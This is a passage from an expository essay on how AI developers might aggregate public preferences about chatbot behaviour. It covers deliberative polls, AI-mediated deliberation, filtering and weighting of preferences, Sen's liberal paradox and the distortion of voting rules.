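### Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

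Asking for reasons can also create disagreements that nobody needed to resolve. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any deeper principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein considers this a source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show one another respect. Nora and Omar, for example, can agree that the model should refuse the politician poem without settling whose reason is better.

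A variation on the lock-picking example shows how reasons can undo such an agreement. Suppose the chatbot should comply only if a third condition also holds, that it can explain the method accurately. Mia, Ben and Tess each doubt a different one of the three conditions and accept the other two, so all three want the chatbot to refuse. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a developer who decides by premises would make it comply.

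People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which help people write a constitution, from agreements on particular practices, which help them live under it. Many statements in Collective Constitutional AI, such as "AI should be respectful", are abstract, so their high scores don't show that participants would agree about particular answers.

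Collecting only judgments on cases would avoid these problems, but the developer would still have to decide which new requests resemble the old ones. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The son can't tell which parts of his father's action to copy. Sunstein himself concedes that reasoning from one case to another requires some criteria for deciding which similarities matter.

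Narrow reasons can provide those criteria without agreement on a general theory. A developer could ask participants why they judged a particular response as they did, and what change to the request would change their judgment. Nora would say she would accept a poem about an imaginary politician, and Omar would say he would accept one about a former colleague. If the developer also keeps Nora's and Omar's original judgments, a rule inferred from their reasons need not override a case on which they agree.

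## The case for admitting judgments formed after discussion

People sometimes give poor reasons for their survey answers because they hadn't thought about the question before. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that decision-makers should find out what people would think after learning about the issue and discussing it with others. In 1988 he proposed the deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of the public before and after they do so.

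### Answers without much thought behind them

Fishkin's lab at Stanford attributes uninformed answers to "rational ignorance". One person's opinion hardly ever changes a public decision, so people have little reason to spend time studying it. Ordinary polls therefore mostly record impressions of headlines and sound bites, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

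People also give opinions on things they can't identify. In November 2025, the lab and Meta, which sells AI glasses, held a forum about them with 319 Americans. Before the event, 87% gave an answer other than "don't know" when asked whether the glasses should decide for themselves when to record, but only 46% could pick the correct description of AI wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Some of those who couldn't may have understood the question from its wording, but many were probably making up an opinion as they answered.

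Philosophers have long imagined what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) want to replace this thought experiment with an actual experiment by improving the conditions as far as possible and observing what people then think.

Participants have to answer in some format after the discussion, so the limits on combining rankings or scores still apply. But discussion can bring in information that the format leaves out. In the vote on helping users find a stranger's address, the ten people in hiding could tell the other 90 what they had at stake. If they persuaded 41 of the 90, the feature would lose by 51 to 49, without anyone having to measure how strongly people felt.

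### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023 the lab and Meta held a forum on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure, which went as follows in the United States:

1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 people about the proposals and asked whether they would join a weekend of online discussion. Of these, 1,357 were interested.
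2. The organizers invited 968 of them and assigned the other 389 to a control group, which would answer the surveys but not attend.
3. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software ran the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in if anyone was uncivil.
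5. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for everyone.
6. The 393 people who had taken part completed a second survey, as did 238 members of the control group.

The control group matters because opinions can change without any discussion. Participants rated a proposal to let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average rating fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the control group's rating fell too. Discussion accounts for the difference between the two declines, about 0.6 points.

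### What changed in the forums on AI

The result on past conversations reversed after discussion. Beforehand, 44% of the American participants favored using them without telling the user and 36% opposed it. Afterward, 34% were in favor and 52% against. A developer who relied on the first survey could have adopted a practice that most participants opposed after discussing it.

Most changes were smaller. Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 comparisons. The two groups' changes differed significantly in 30, including 11 in Spain but only four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed opinions, though on most questions a developer would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey.

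Some of the 30 may also have had causes other than discussion. In Germany, five of the eight significant changes concerned proposals on which participants had started out significantly different from the control group. All five changes brought the groups closer together, as would happen if part of the original gap were due to chance. The share of American participants who had ever used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so trying one may also have changed some minds.

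In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, opposition to letting the glasses decide when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support fell only from 18% to 16%, so most of the net increase came from people who had been in the middle or had no opinion. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. But the lab compared participants with a control group only before the event, so it is unclear how much of these changes came from the discussion.

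Participants also learned less than the term "informed opinion" might suggest. The share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

The same month, the lab held a forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The 503 participants in India and the United States were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, they became more open to those tasks if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their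 location or language. Conditions like these are more useful to a developer than an average rating because they indicate which product change would make people more comfortable with agents.

### Discussion compared with a chatbot conversation

Participants in a deliberative poll read, listen to experts and talk to people who disagree with them, and any of these could change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence about which of these matters. Its 4,088 participants, Americans recruited online, each talked to one of six chatbots. Three quarters discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel as a control group. Of the 65 proposals, 34 came from the 2023 forum on chatbots.

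The conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support here too, on AI and on other political questions. The travel group showed no such pattern. Much of the average change in a deliberative poll may therefore come from information and private reflection, which don't require a weekend of discussion. Alternatively, the chatbots may have learned the polls' published results during training and leaned toward them.

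The deliberative polls, however, narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged. Hearing from actual opponents may explain the difference, though the poll participants also spent far longer on the questions. Hewitt and colleagues warn that even where the changes from the two methods match, people may have reached them in very different ways.

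### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion could also help with majority cycles, which can't occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line of options. People might find such a line by talking, even if they still disagree about which option on it is best.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, give the example of energy policy. People learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost will do the reverse. List calls their shared view of the trade-off "meta-agreement".

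To test the idea, List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls in which participants had ranked options on 13 issues. For each issue they calculated

S = (largest number of people whose rankings fit the same line) / (number of people).

If everyone's rankings fit one line, S is 1. With three options and no ties, S is at least two-thirds, because some option is ranked last by at most a third of the people, and putting that option in the middle of the line makes everyone else's rankings fit.

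On average, S rose by 0.10 after discussion. The increase averaged 0.14 on the seven issues that had received little public attention and 0.12 on three that had received somewhat more. S didn't rise on the three most prominent issues, which included whether Australia should become a republic. The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

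People did not generally come to agree on the best option. In one Texas poll on electricity, the most popular policy's share of first choices fell from 72% to 35%, while S rose from 0.37 to 0.50. S rose by an average of 0.15 among participants who knew more at the end, and by 0.05 among the rest. This suggests that participants weren't just copying the views of politicians they liked.

A higher S makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. In the earlier example of 23 voters, only four rank Z last, so S is 19/23, or 0.83, yet there is still a cycle. In the deliberative polls, each of the 13 issues had an option before the discussion that no other option could beat by a majority, so the polls did not show discussion removing a cycle. They did show that discussion can change the result, because on eight issues a different option was unbeaten afterward.

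Many questions about chatbots are unfamiliar enough for discussion to have a similar effect, but fitting everyone onto one line can mean losing a consideration that matters to some of them. Suppose the group comes to see the issue as purely one of caution. Some members had ranked the cautious answer last because they resent being lectured. Their rankings may now start to fit the line only because the group has stopped considering respect for the user.

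### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers tried a different approach with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants each write an opinion for the mediator instead of talking to one another. The mediator drafts a statement for the whole group, then revises it after participants write critiques, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains.

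The system uses one language model to write candidate statements and another, a reward model, to predict how strongly people will endorse them. The experiment, published in 2024, involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time, and the revised statements reflected minority critiques.

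This is a modest lead over the human mediators, but the method could handle far more opinions than a person. It also produces text that a developer could put into a constitution. However, the statement most people will endorse may be as vague as "be helpful and avoid harm".

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views through discussion. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because it doesn't ask groups to agree, and participants answer the final survey individually. A developer could use the Habermas Machine similarly, by having participants consider its statement before they answer on their own.

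People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a German study of 1,850 people in which participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They hadn't seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. But if skeptics stay away, the group's statement will leave out their views.

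### Polarization and domination

Discussion can also make opinions worse. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, distinguishes three effects that critics attribute to small groups. Members' opinions may become more alike (homogenization), or the group's average may move toward the extreme it was already closer to (polarization) or toward the views of certain members (domination).

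Discussion could polarize a group in which eight of ten people want a chatbot to answer sensitive requests in full. Members will probably hear more arguments for full answers than against them, and those who want to fit in have a reason to agree with the majority. If a developer then surveyed the group, people's answers would depend partly on who else happened to be in it.

Deliberative polls reduce this risk by mixing people at random, giving them arguments on both sides and asking for their final answers individually. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the spread of participants' opinions narrowed slightly, as did the gap between the parties, which is reassuring. Some small groups could still have moved toward opposite extremes and partly cancelled each other out. The narrower spread could also be a sign of homogenization, and the figures alone don't show whether people felt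 pressure to conform or were persuaded by good arguments.

Random mixing can also leave out the people with the most to say. If one person in ten is in hiding, about 35% of groups of ten will include no one in hiding. In the other groups, that person may not want to explain their situation to strangers on a video call, so the briefing would have to include their case.

Software can partly solve the problem of confident speakers. In the forum on AI glasses, over 90% of participants agreed that the platform had given everyone a chance to take part. But even with equal speaking time, one person can be far more persuasive than the others, whether because they have better arguments or because they sound like an expert. And 20% of participants felt that the platform itself had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

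### Who writes the briefing

Participants who know little about an issue will rely on the materials the organizers give them, so Stanford has outsiders check those materials. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, these reviewers included academics and staff from civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Meta's involvement is still a reason for suspicion. The Stanford lab's figures cover ten national samples from forums held with Meta between 2023 and 2025, including a forum on AI agents with about 900 participants in five countries. In all ten samples, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after the discussion, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Learning more about AI may have reassured people, or the materials may have been too favorable to it.

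Other results are evidence against a simple bias toward the company. Participants turned against glasses that record without being prompted and chatbots that use past conversations without saying so. Opinion also shifted differently across countries that had the same agenda. Compared with their control groups, Brazilians became less supportive of chatbots drawing on international organizations' perspectives when these conflict with local ones, while Spaniards became more supportive. A briefing that pushed everyone toward one answer would be unlikely to produce opposite shifts.

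Checking the arguments for balance doesn't ensure that the right proposals are on the list. Participants in the forum on AI glasses considered three proposals: the glasses could decide automatically when to record, suggest recording and ask the wearer's permission, or record only when the wearer told them to. Participants repeatedly raised the privacy of other people, but none of the proposals gave the people being filmed a say. The 86% who supported giving the wearer control were therefore choosing from a list that left out one of their main concerns.

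Having experts write the list does not solve the problem. Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes an American poll on democratic reform for which Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists choose the proposals. That protects against a partisan agenda, but political scientists of both parties may overlook the same things. Letting participants add proposals before the final survey, as in Collective Constitutional AI, would help more.

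### People who did not take part

Suppose a developer follows the American participants' final view and stops using past conversations unless it tells users. Most users never attended the forum, and if they resemble the participants before the forum, more of them favor undisclosed use than oppose it. O'Flynn and Sood write in *What Would Dahl Say?* that important decisions in a democracy depend on the views of the people they will bind. These users could fairly ask why other people's change of mind should count for more than their own opinion.

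Fishkin answers that the final survey represents what the wider public would conclude if it had the same opportunity to learn and discuss. That requires participants to resemble everyone else, and the 2023 forum is only partly convincing on this point. Across the four countries, 9.4% of the people YouGov first surveyed took part. Statistical weighting can correct for too few young people or too many graduates, but it can't fully correct for participants' willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The opposite changes in Brazil and Spain also show that one country's participants can't represent another's, which is a problem for a chatbot with users around the world.

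Correctly predicting what people would agree to after discussion is not the same as getting their consent. A doctor who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation after reading the medical literature still has to ask. The comparison is imperfect, because a patient can decide alone while a chatbot needs some default behavior for everyone. Any survey also leaves most people out, whether or not respondents confer first. A problem specific to deliberative polls is that they may give the developer a reason to overrule what most people currently want.

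Letting everyone deliberate would remove the difficulty, but Fishkin himself describes a trilemma among wide participation, equality and quality of discussion. AI mediators could summarize thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. Most users won't do that for each decision about a chatbot.

A developer could publish the arguments that changed participants' minds, so that critics could check them, and show them to a new sample of people who hadn't attended the discussion. If the new sample's opinions changed in the same direction, the developer would have better grounds for acting on the result. If they didn't, the original change might have depended on something about the event or the people who came.

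Sometimes the developer can also avoid the conflict by choosing an option that people support both before and after discussion. In the 2023 forum, one proposal would let chatbots use past conversations only if users knew about it and could see and delete their history. Among the American participants, 67% favored the proposal before the discussion and 78% afterward.

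## The case for refusing or discounting some inputs

Even after discussion that may change people's minds, some participants will want things that a developer has reason to ignore. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Adding up everyone's satisfaction could then favor removing the minority. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) uses this and similar cases to argue that some preferences shouldn't count.

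Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether a chatbot should answer questions about a small religion. The 20 who belong to the religion would each lose 30 units if the chatbot refused. The other 980 dislike the religion and would each gain 1 unit from knowing that the chatbot refuses. Refusing wins by 980 to 600 when the units are added up, and by 980 to 20 in a simple vote.

The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied to such cases that real prejudice is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. Chang answers that even mild prejudice can outweigh it if enough people share it. In this example, it takes more than 30 mildly prejudiced people for each member of the religion. If the developer counted their satisfaction at a tenth of its strength, it would take more than 300. A discount only raises the threshold, so a developer who wants to rule out this result has to give the prejudice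 no weight.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

The usual remedy is a right that protects people whatever the total. In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) calls this retreat to rights "premature". He thinks it seems necessary only because theorists reduce preferences to numbers and rankings, when there is much more to them. If some preferences are dirty, he would first see whether they can be laundered. Chang describes Goodin's method as an "input filter", which excludes certain kinds of preference. In the religion case, the filter would remove the 980 people's dislike before anyone added up the totals.

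A filter needs information about why people want something, and its defenders disagree about which preferences it should remove.

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our moral obligations to others rest on goodwill toward everyone, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, people with malicious preferences still belong to the moral community, but "not with [their] whole personality". A developer who followed Harsanyi would therefore ignore a participant's malicious answer and keep the rest.

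### Preferences about how others should live

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school might favor excluding Black applicants because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises them, an external one. External preferences can also be free of malice, such as moral disapproval of contraception or a special fondness for people like oneself.

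Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others respect them or their way of life. That conflicts with treating everyone as an equal, which he saw as the main attraction of utilitarianism. He also said that counting these preferences is double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out undercounts the people who hold them, and Chang agrees that Dworkin's charge of double counting presupposes what he should prove.

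Dworkin also argued that a utilitarian can't be neutral about a Nazi's view that Jews' preferences should count for less, because utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences count equally. Chang points out that a utilitarian can believe a view is false and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it. But such a utilitarian becomes partly a "political pollster", who acts on popular views that utilitarianism rejects. Dworkin's argument would also exclude preferences based on any rival moral theory, even an egalitarian one.

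Chang keeps Dworkin's distinction but would count moral views that people apply to their own lives. Dworkin's version would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, which seems wrong. Under Chang's version, a user's wish that a chatbot never swear at them counts even if the reason is religious, but their wish that it never swear at anyone else doesn't.

This filter is hard for a developer to use, because a survey about how a chatbot should treat everyone asks mostly for external preferences. Applying it literally would discard most of a publicly written constitution. The developer could instead treat such answers as proposals for others to assess on their merits, rather than as preferences to add up. Dworkin objects to letting the disapproval of the 980 outweigh the interests of the 20, which doesn't rule out listening to the arguments of the 980.

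Some wishes about other people also protect the person who has them. The ten people in hiding care what a chatbot tells strangers because their own safety depends on it. A developer who knows only that they want to restrict other users could mistake this for meddling, so this filter works only if participants give reasons.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People can also want too little. The philosopher Jon Elster made a standard example of the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want only what they can get, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind researchers, lists these "adaptive" preferences as one reason why aligning AI with people's observed choices isn't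 enough.

Suppose chatbots have always worked badly in a certain language. Its speakers have come to expect clumsy answers and rate the value of fluent ones at 1 point. Speakers of other languages, who know what fluent answers are like, rate it at 5. A developer that adds up the scores will work on the other languages instead.

Giving these speakers' answers less weight would make things worse, because the speakers would lose influence for having been badly served. Their answers need to be corrected upward instead. Harsanyi offers a partial basis for this, because he wanted to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. The basis is only partial because someone may know that a better answer is possible and still have stopped hoping for it.

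Outsiders can also mistake contentment for resignation, and some people really do prefer short, plain answers. To leave the judgment with participants, the developer could let them use a fluent version for a few weeks and then ask them again.

### Two readers and one book

Sen showed in 1970 that respecting people's personal choices can conflict with respecting their unanimous preferences. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next like to read it, and would least like it to go unread. This gives three comparisons:

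- "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads", because what Lewd reads is Lewd's affair.
- "Nobody reads" beats "Prude reads", because what Prude reads is Prude's affair.
- "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads", because both of them prefer it.

These form a cycle, so no ranking can respect all three. Sen proved more generally, in a result known as the liberal paradox, that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one personal choice each.

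A chatbot can produce the same conflict. Suppose Ruth and Leo each have a setting for frank or guarded answers about sex. Ruth wants guarded answers for herself and Leo wants frank ones, but each cares more about the other's setting. Ruth hates the thought of Leo getting frank answers, and Leo would enjoy Ruth's embarrassment if she got them.

| Ruth's answers | Leo's answers | Ruth's ranking | Leo's ranking |
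|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Guarded | 1st | 4th |
| Frank | Guarded | 2nd | 2nd |
| Guarded | Frank | 3rd | 3rd |
| Frank | Frank | 4th | 1st |

If each controls their own setting, Ruth gets guarded answers and Leo gets frank ones, an outcome both rank third. Both prefer the reverse, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences would give each of them answers they don't want to read.

Now suppose that Ruth and Leo had given these same rankings to four designs for a screen they share. Few people would object to replacing the design that both rank third with the one that both rank second. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the objection to swapping the answers must rest on something that a developer who collects only rankings doesn't know, namely whose business each setting is.

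Filtering out external preferences gives the same result as letting Ruth and Leo choose for themselves, but both would prefer a different result. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, generalized this objection. They argued that any standard that gives weight to something besides people's utilities will sometimes make everyone worse off.

Chang's answer comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who proposed letting people waive their rights. Ruth and Leo could then agree to swap without being forced. Sen objected that this lets unanimous preferences override personal rights whenever the two conflict. Chang replies that this happens only when the people who hold the rights care more about meddling than about their own rights.

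But the swap would be hard to maintain. Once they had agreed, each could get their first choice by switching back, Leo to frank answers and Ruth to guarded ones, so the developer would have to lock their settings. Also, saying in a survey that they would like the swap is not the same as agreeing to make it. A developer can let users control their own settings by default and leave swaps to people who actually agree to them.

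### Claims instead of preferences

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behavior to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that result from a fair process.

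*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes an account that considers four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which contains an earlier version, lists ways a system can disproportionately favor one party over another. It favors users over society if it lets them dominate other people, developers over users if it manipulates users for the developer's benefit, and society over users if it unduly limits their freedom for a collective goal. A system also fails if it harms users or society without benefiting anyone.

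The list does not include favoring users over the developer. Strong privacy protections might deprive a company of valuable data, but the report treats this as a commercial problem that need not matter ethically. It therefore discounts the developer's own wishes as well as some of the public's.

On this account, what is disproportionate depends on principles with the right kind of public support, not on the size of people's gains and losses. In the address case, the developer would ask whether a fair process could produce a principle that lets strangers find people in hiding, rather than compare gains of 90 with losses of 200. People in hiding would have a claim even if they never used the chatbot, whereas a survey of users would miss them.

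### What others could accept

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. This is close to public reason, a tradition associated with John Rawls, in which people must justify shared rules with reasons that others could accept despite their different religions and philosophies.

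The test applies to reasons more than to preferences. Suppose two participants want a chatbot to refuse questions about contraception. One says that her church forbids it, and the other says that the chatbot often gets the doses wrong. People of any religion could accept the second reason and check whether it is true. That reason would no longer justify refusing if the chatbot started getting the doses right.

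Someone has to judge what other people could accept. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites Jürgen Habermas's distinction between working out a justification alone and arguing with the people affected. Language models could simulate those people's objections, but the paper reports that current simulations fall short on contested ethical questions. A developer that relied on these simulations might conclude that everyone could accept its policy when it hadn't heard from the people who couldn't.

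Public reason is also a hard standard to meet. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that when people reasonably disagree with a system's answer to a moral question, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI give them neither a good reason to think the answer is right nor a good political reason to accept it anyway. Removing malicious votes from a survey wouldn't give either reason to someone who voted in good faith and lost.

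### Weighting participants

A developer can also collect information about the participants themselves and give some of them more weight. This usually breaks anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. Formally, if x₁ to xₙ are the participants' votes, an anonymous rule f satisfies

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π of the participants.

Suppose a nurse's vote counts three times and two other participants' votes count once each. If the nurse votes to refuse a medical question and the others vote to answer it, refusing wins by 3 to 2. If the nurse swaps votes with one of the others, answering wins by 4 to 1, even though two people still voted to answer and one to refuse. If the nurse's vote counted 1.5 times instead, any two participants would outvote the third, so the rule would remain anonymous in practice, meaning the result would not depend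 on who cast which vote.

The weighted rule can still treat people alike in a weaker sense, because any other participant's vote would also count three times if they were the nurse. Whether this is fair depends on whether being the nurse justifies the extra weight.

Giving people more weight for their **expertise** is easiest to justify when a question has a correct answer. Suppose a toxicologist has a 90% chance of being right about whether an answer is dangerous, and four other participants each have a 60% chance. If their errors are independent, a simple majority is right about 79% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each person's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is their chance of being right. Under this rule, the toxicologist outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time.

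There is no comparable way to find the right weights for moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that people are uncertain both which norms are right and how to settle the matter. This uncertainty leaves the case for deferring to moral experts incomplete, and democratic approaches try to complete it with a political justification. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either approach is enough alone and suggest combining them. A developer could, for instance, let toxicologists estimate the danger and the public decide how much danger is acceptable.

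Weighting votes by **stake** could protect the ten people in hiding. To overturn a vote of 90 to 10, each of their votes would have to count more than nine times as much as each of the others. Unlike a report of strong feeling, a stake is partly a fact about someone's situation that others can check. But people in hiding would have to prove to a developer that they are in hiding.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It favors some randomness in automated decisions. If the developer chose the address policy by lottery, with odds proportional to losses of 200 and gains of 90, the ten would have a 69% chance of protection. A lottery is a poor way to decide whether a stalker can find someone, though it may be fair when people compete for a single job.

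**Group membership** can correct for an unrepresentative sample. If people over 65 are a fifth of users but only a tenth of participants, a developer can give each of their votes a weight of 2 and everyone else's a weight of about 0.89. This breaks anonymity, the rule that every participant's vote counts equally, to approximate a vote in which all users count equally.

Protecting minorities goes further, because it can mean scoring two proposals differently when they have the same number of supporters. Suppose there are 70 speakers of one language and 30 of another, and the developer multiplies the two groups' shares of support, as in Collective Constitutional AI. A proposal supported by all 70 speakers of the first language and nobody else scores 0. A proposal supported by 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 scores 0.49. The Collective Constitutional AI experiment didn't break anonymity, because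 it grouped participants by their votes, so two participants who swapped all their votes would have swapped groups too.

### Who controls the filter

The main objection to refusing or discounting inputs is that whoever does it can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, 55 participants preferred a full answer and 45 preferred a refusal. A developer who discarded 11 of the 55 votes as prejudiced would make refusal win by 45 to 44.

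Moderators in Collective Constitutional AI removed proposals they considered offensive or irrelevant. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes similar power among annotators, who compare a model's answers using principles such as "respect privacy". Like judges, they must interpret the principles and decide which one prevails when they conflict, but their decisions receive little scrutiny. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", which creates a false sense that a system meets ethical standards, and proposes ways to measure annotators' discretion. A developer could measure the discretion involved in filtering inputs by having two teams apply the same filter separately and reporting how often they disagree.

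Without a filter, the outcome depends on how common prejudice is, so refusing to filter isn't neutral either. This is a reason to have a filter, but not a reason for the developer to control it. Lange argues that because users of AI assistants often depend on a developer whose decisions they can't check, the developer owes them duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor. A company that secretly filtered out its users' complaints about advertising would seem to violate at least the duties of loyalty and candor.

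Defenders of filtering mostly respond by proposing procedures. Harsanyi thought correcting people's preferences was justified if they would approve once they knew about their mistake, and a developer can often ask them. This doesn't work for malice, since malicious people may know exactly what they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests finding principles through public participation, democratic deliberation and hypothetical choices. For example, people could choose a filter without knowing whether they would belong to the 980 or the 20. Schuster and Kilov recommend indirect democratic oversight of controversial decisions, stated justifications and ways to contest them.

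These safeguards depend on some assumptions that have to come from outside them. If all 1,000 people in the religion case voted on the filter knowing which group they were in, the 980 could vote to keep their prejudice in the count. Someone has to decide beforehand that the 20 have equal standing, because a vote on that question would already assume an answer.

A developer can still make its power easier to challenge by publishing the filter before collecting any answers, then reporting the results with and without it. In the vote of 55 to 45, everyone would see that 11 exclusions had changed the winner, and the excluded participants could appeal. If both counts had the same winner, the developer could act on the result without settling the dispute about the filter.

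## How much is lost when only rankings are collected

Filtering and weighting change whose preferences count. But even a developer who counts everyone's preferences equally can choose badly if participants supply only rankings.

Suppose 60% of participants prefer answer X to answer Y by 0.1 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer Y to X by 0.9. Choosing X instead of Y changes average utility by

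0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30.

Now swap the strengths, so that the 60% care by 0.9 and the 40% by 0.1. The change is

0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.50.

Two populations can both favor X by 60 to 40 even though X has the higher average utility in only one of them. A rule that uses only rankings must treat the two populations alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong, and recruiting more participants doesn't help. Average utility is therefore not identifiable from rankings, meaning that populations with different averages can produce the same data.

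### Distortion

To find out how bad the mistake can be, computer scientists use distortion. For a rule f, it is the largest value, over all populations the model allows, of

(highest average utility of any option) / (average utility of what f chooses).

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that participants may get only half the average utility they could have had.

In the first case above, suppose everyone has a utility of 0 for the answer they like less. X then averages 0.06 and Y averages 0.36, so a majority vote picks the answer with one sixth of the average utility. This ratio would grow without limit as the 60%'s utility for X approached 0. Theorists usually prevent this by assuming, for example, that each person's utilities add up to 1. With two options and an evenly split vote, the worst case then occurs when half the people have a utility of 0.5 for each option and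 the other half have 1 for the option that loses. The winner averages 0.25 and the loser 0.75, a distortion of 3. Tossing a coin instead gives an expected average of 0.5, which reduces the distortion to 1.5.

Distortion grows with the number of options. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) summarizes the classical results for m options. Any rule that always picks a single winner has a distortion of at least the order of m². Plurality voting, which elects the most common first choice, achieves this order. Its winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the people, and each of them has a utility of at least 1/m for it, so its average utility is at least 1/m². With ten options, that guarantees only 1% of the maximum. Rules that use a lottery can do better, but their distortion is still at least of the order of √m.

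The Borda count has infinite distortion in this setting. Suppose 50 people rank four options X, Z, W, Y and another 50 rank them Y, Z, W, X. Z wins with 200 points, against 150 each for X and Y and 100 for W. But if everyone cares only about their first choice, Z is worth practically nothing to anyone, while X and Y each have an average value of 0.5.

These bounds are almost useless for a chatbot, because a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible answers.

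### Why inconsistent choices carry information

Gölz and colleagues get much better bounds by assuming that people don't always choose the answer they prefer. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).
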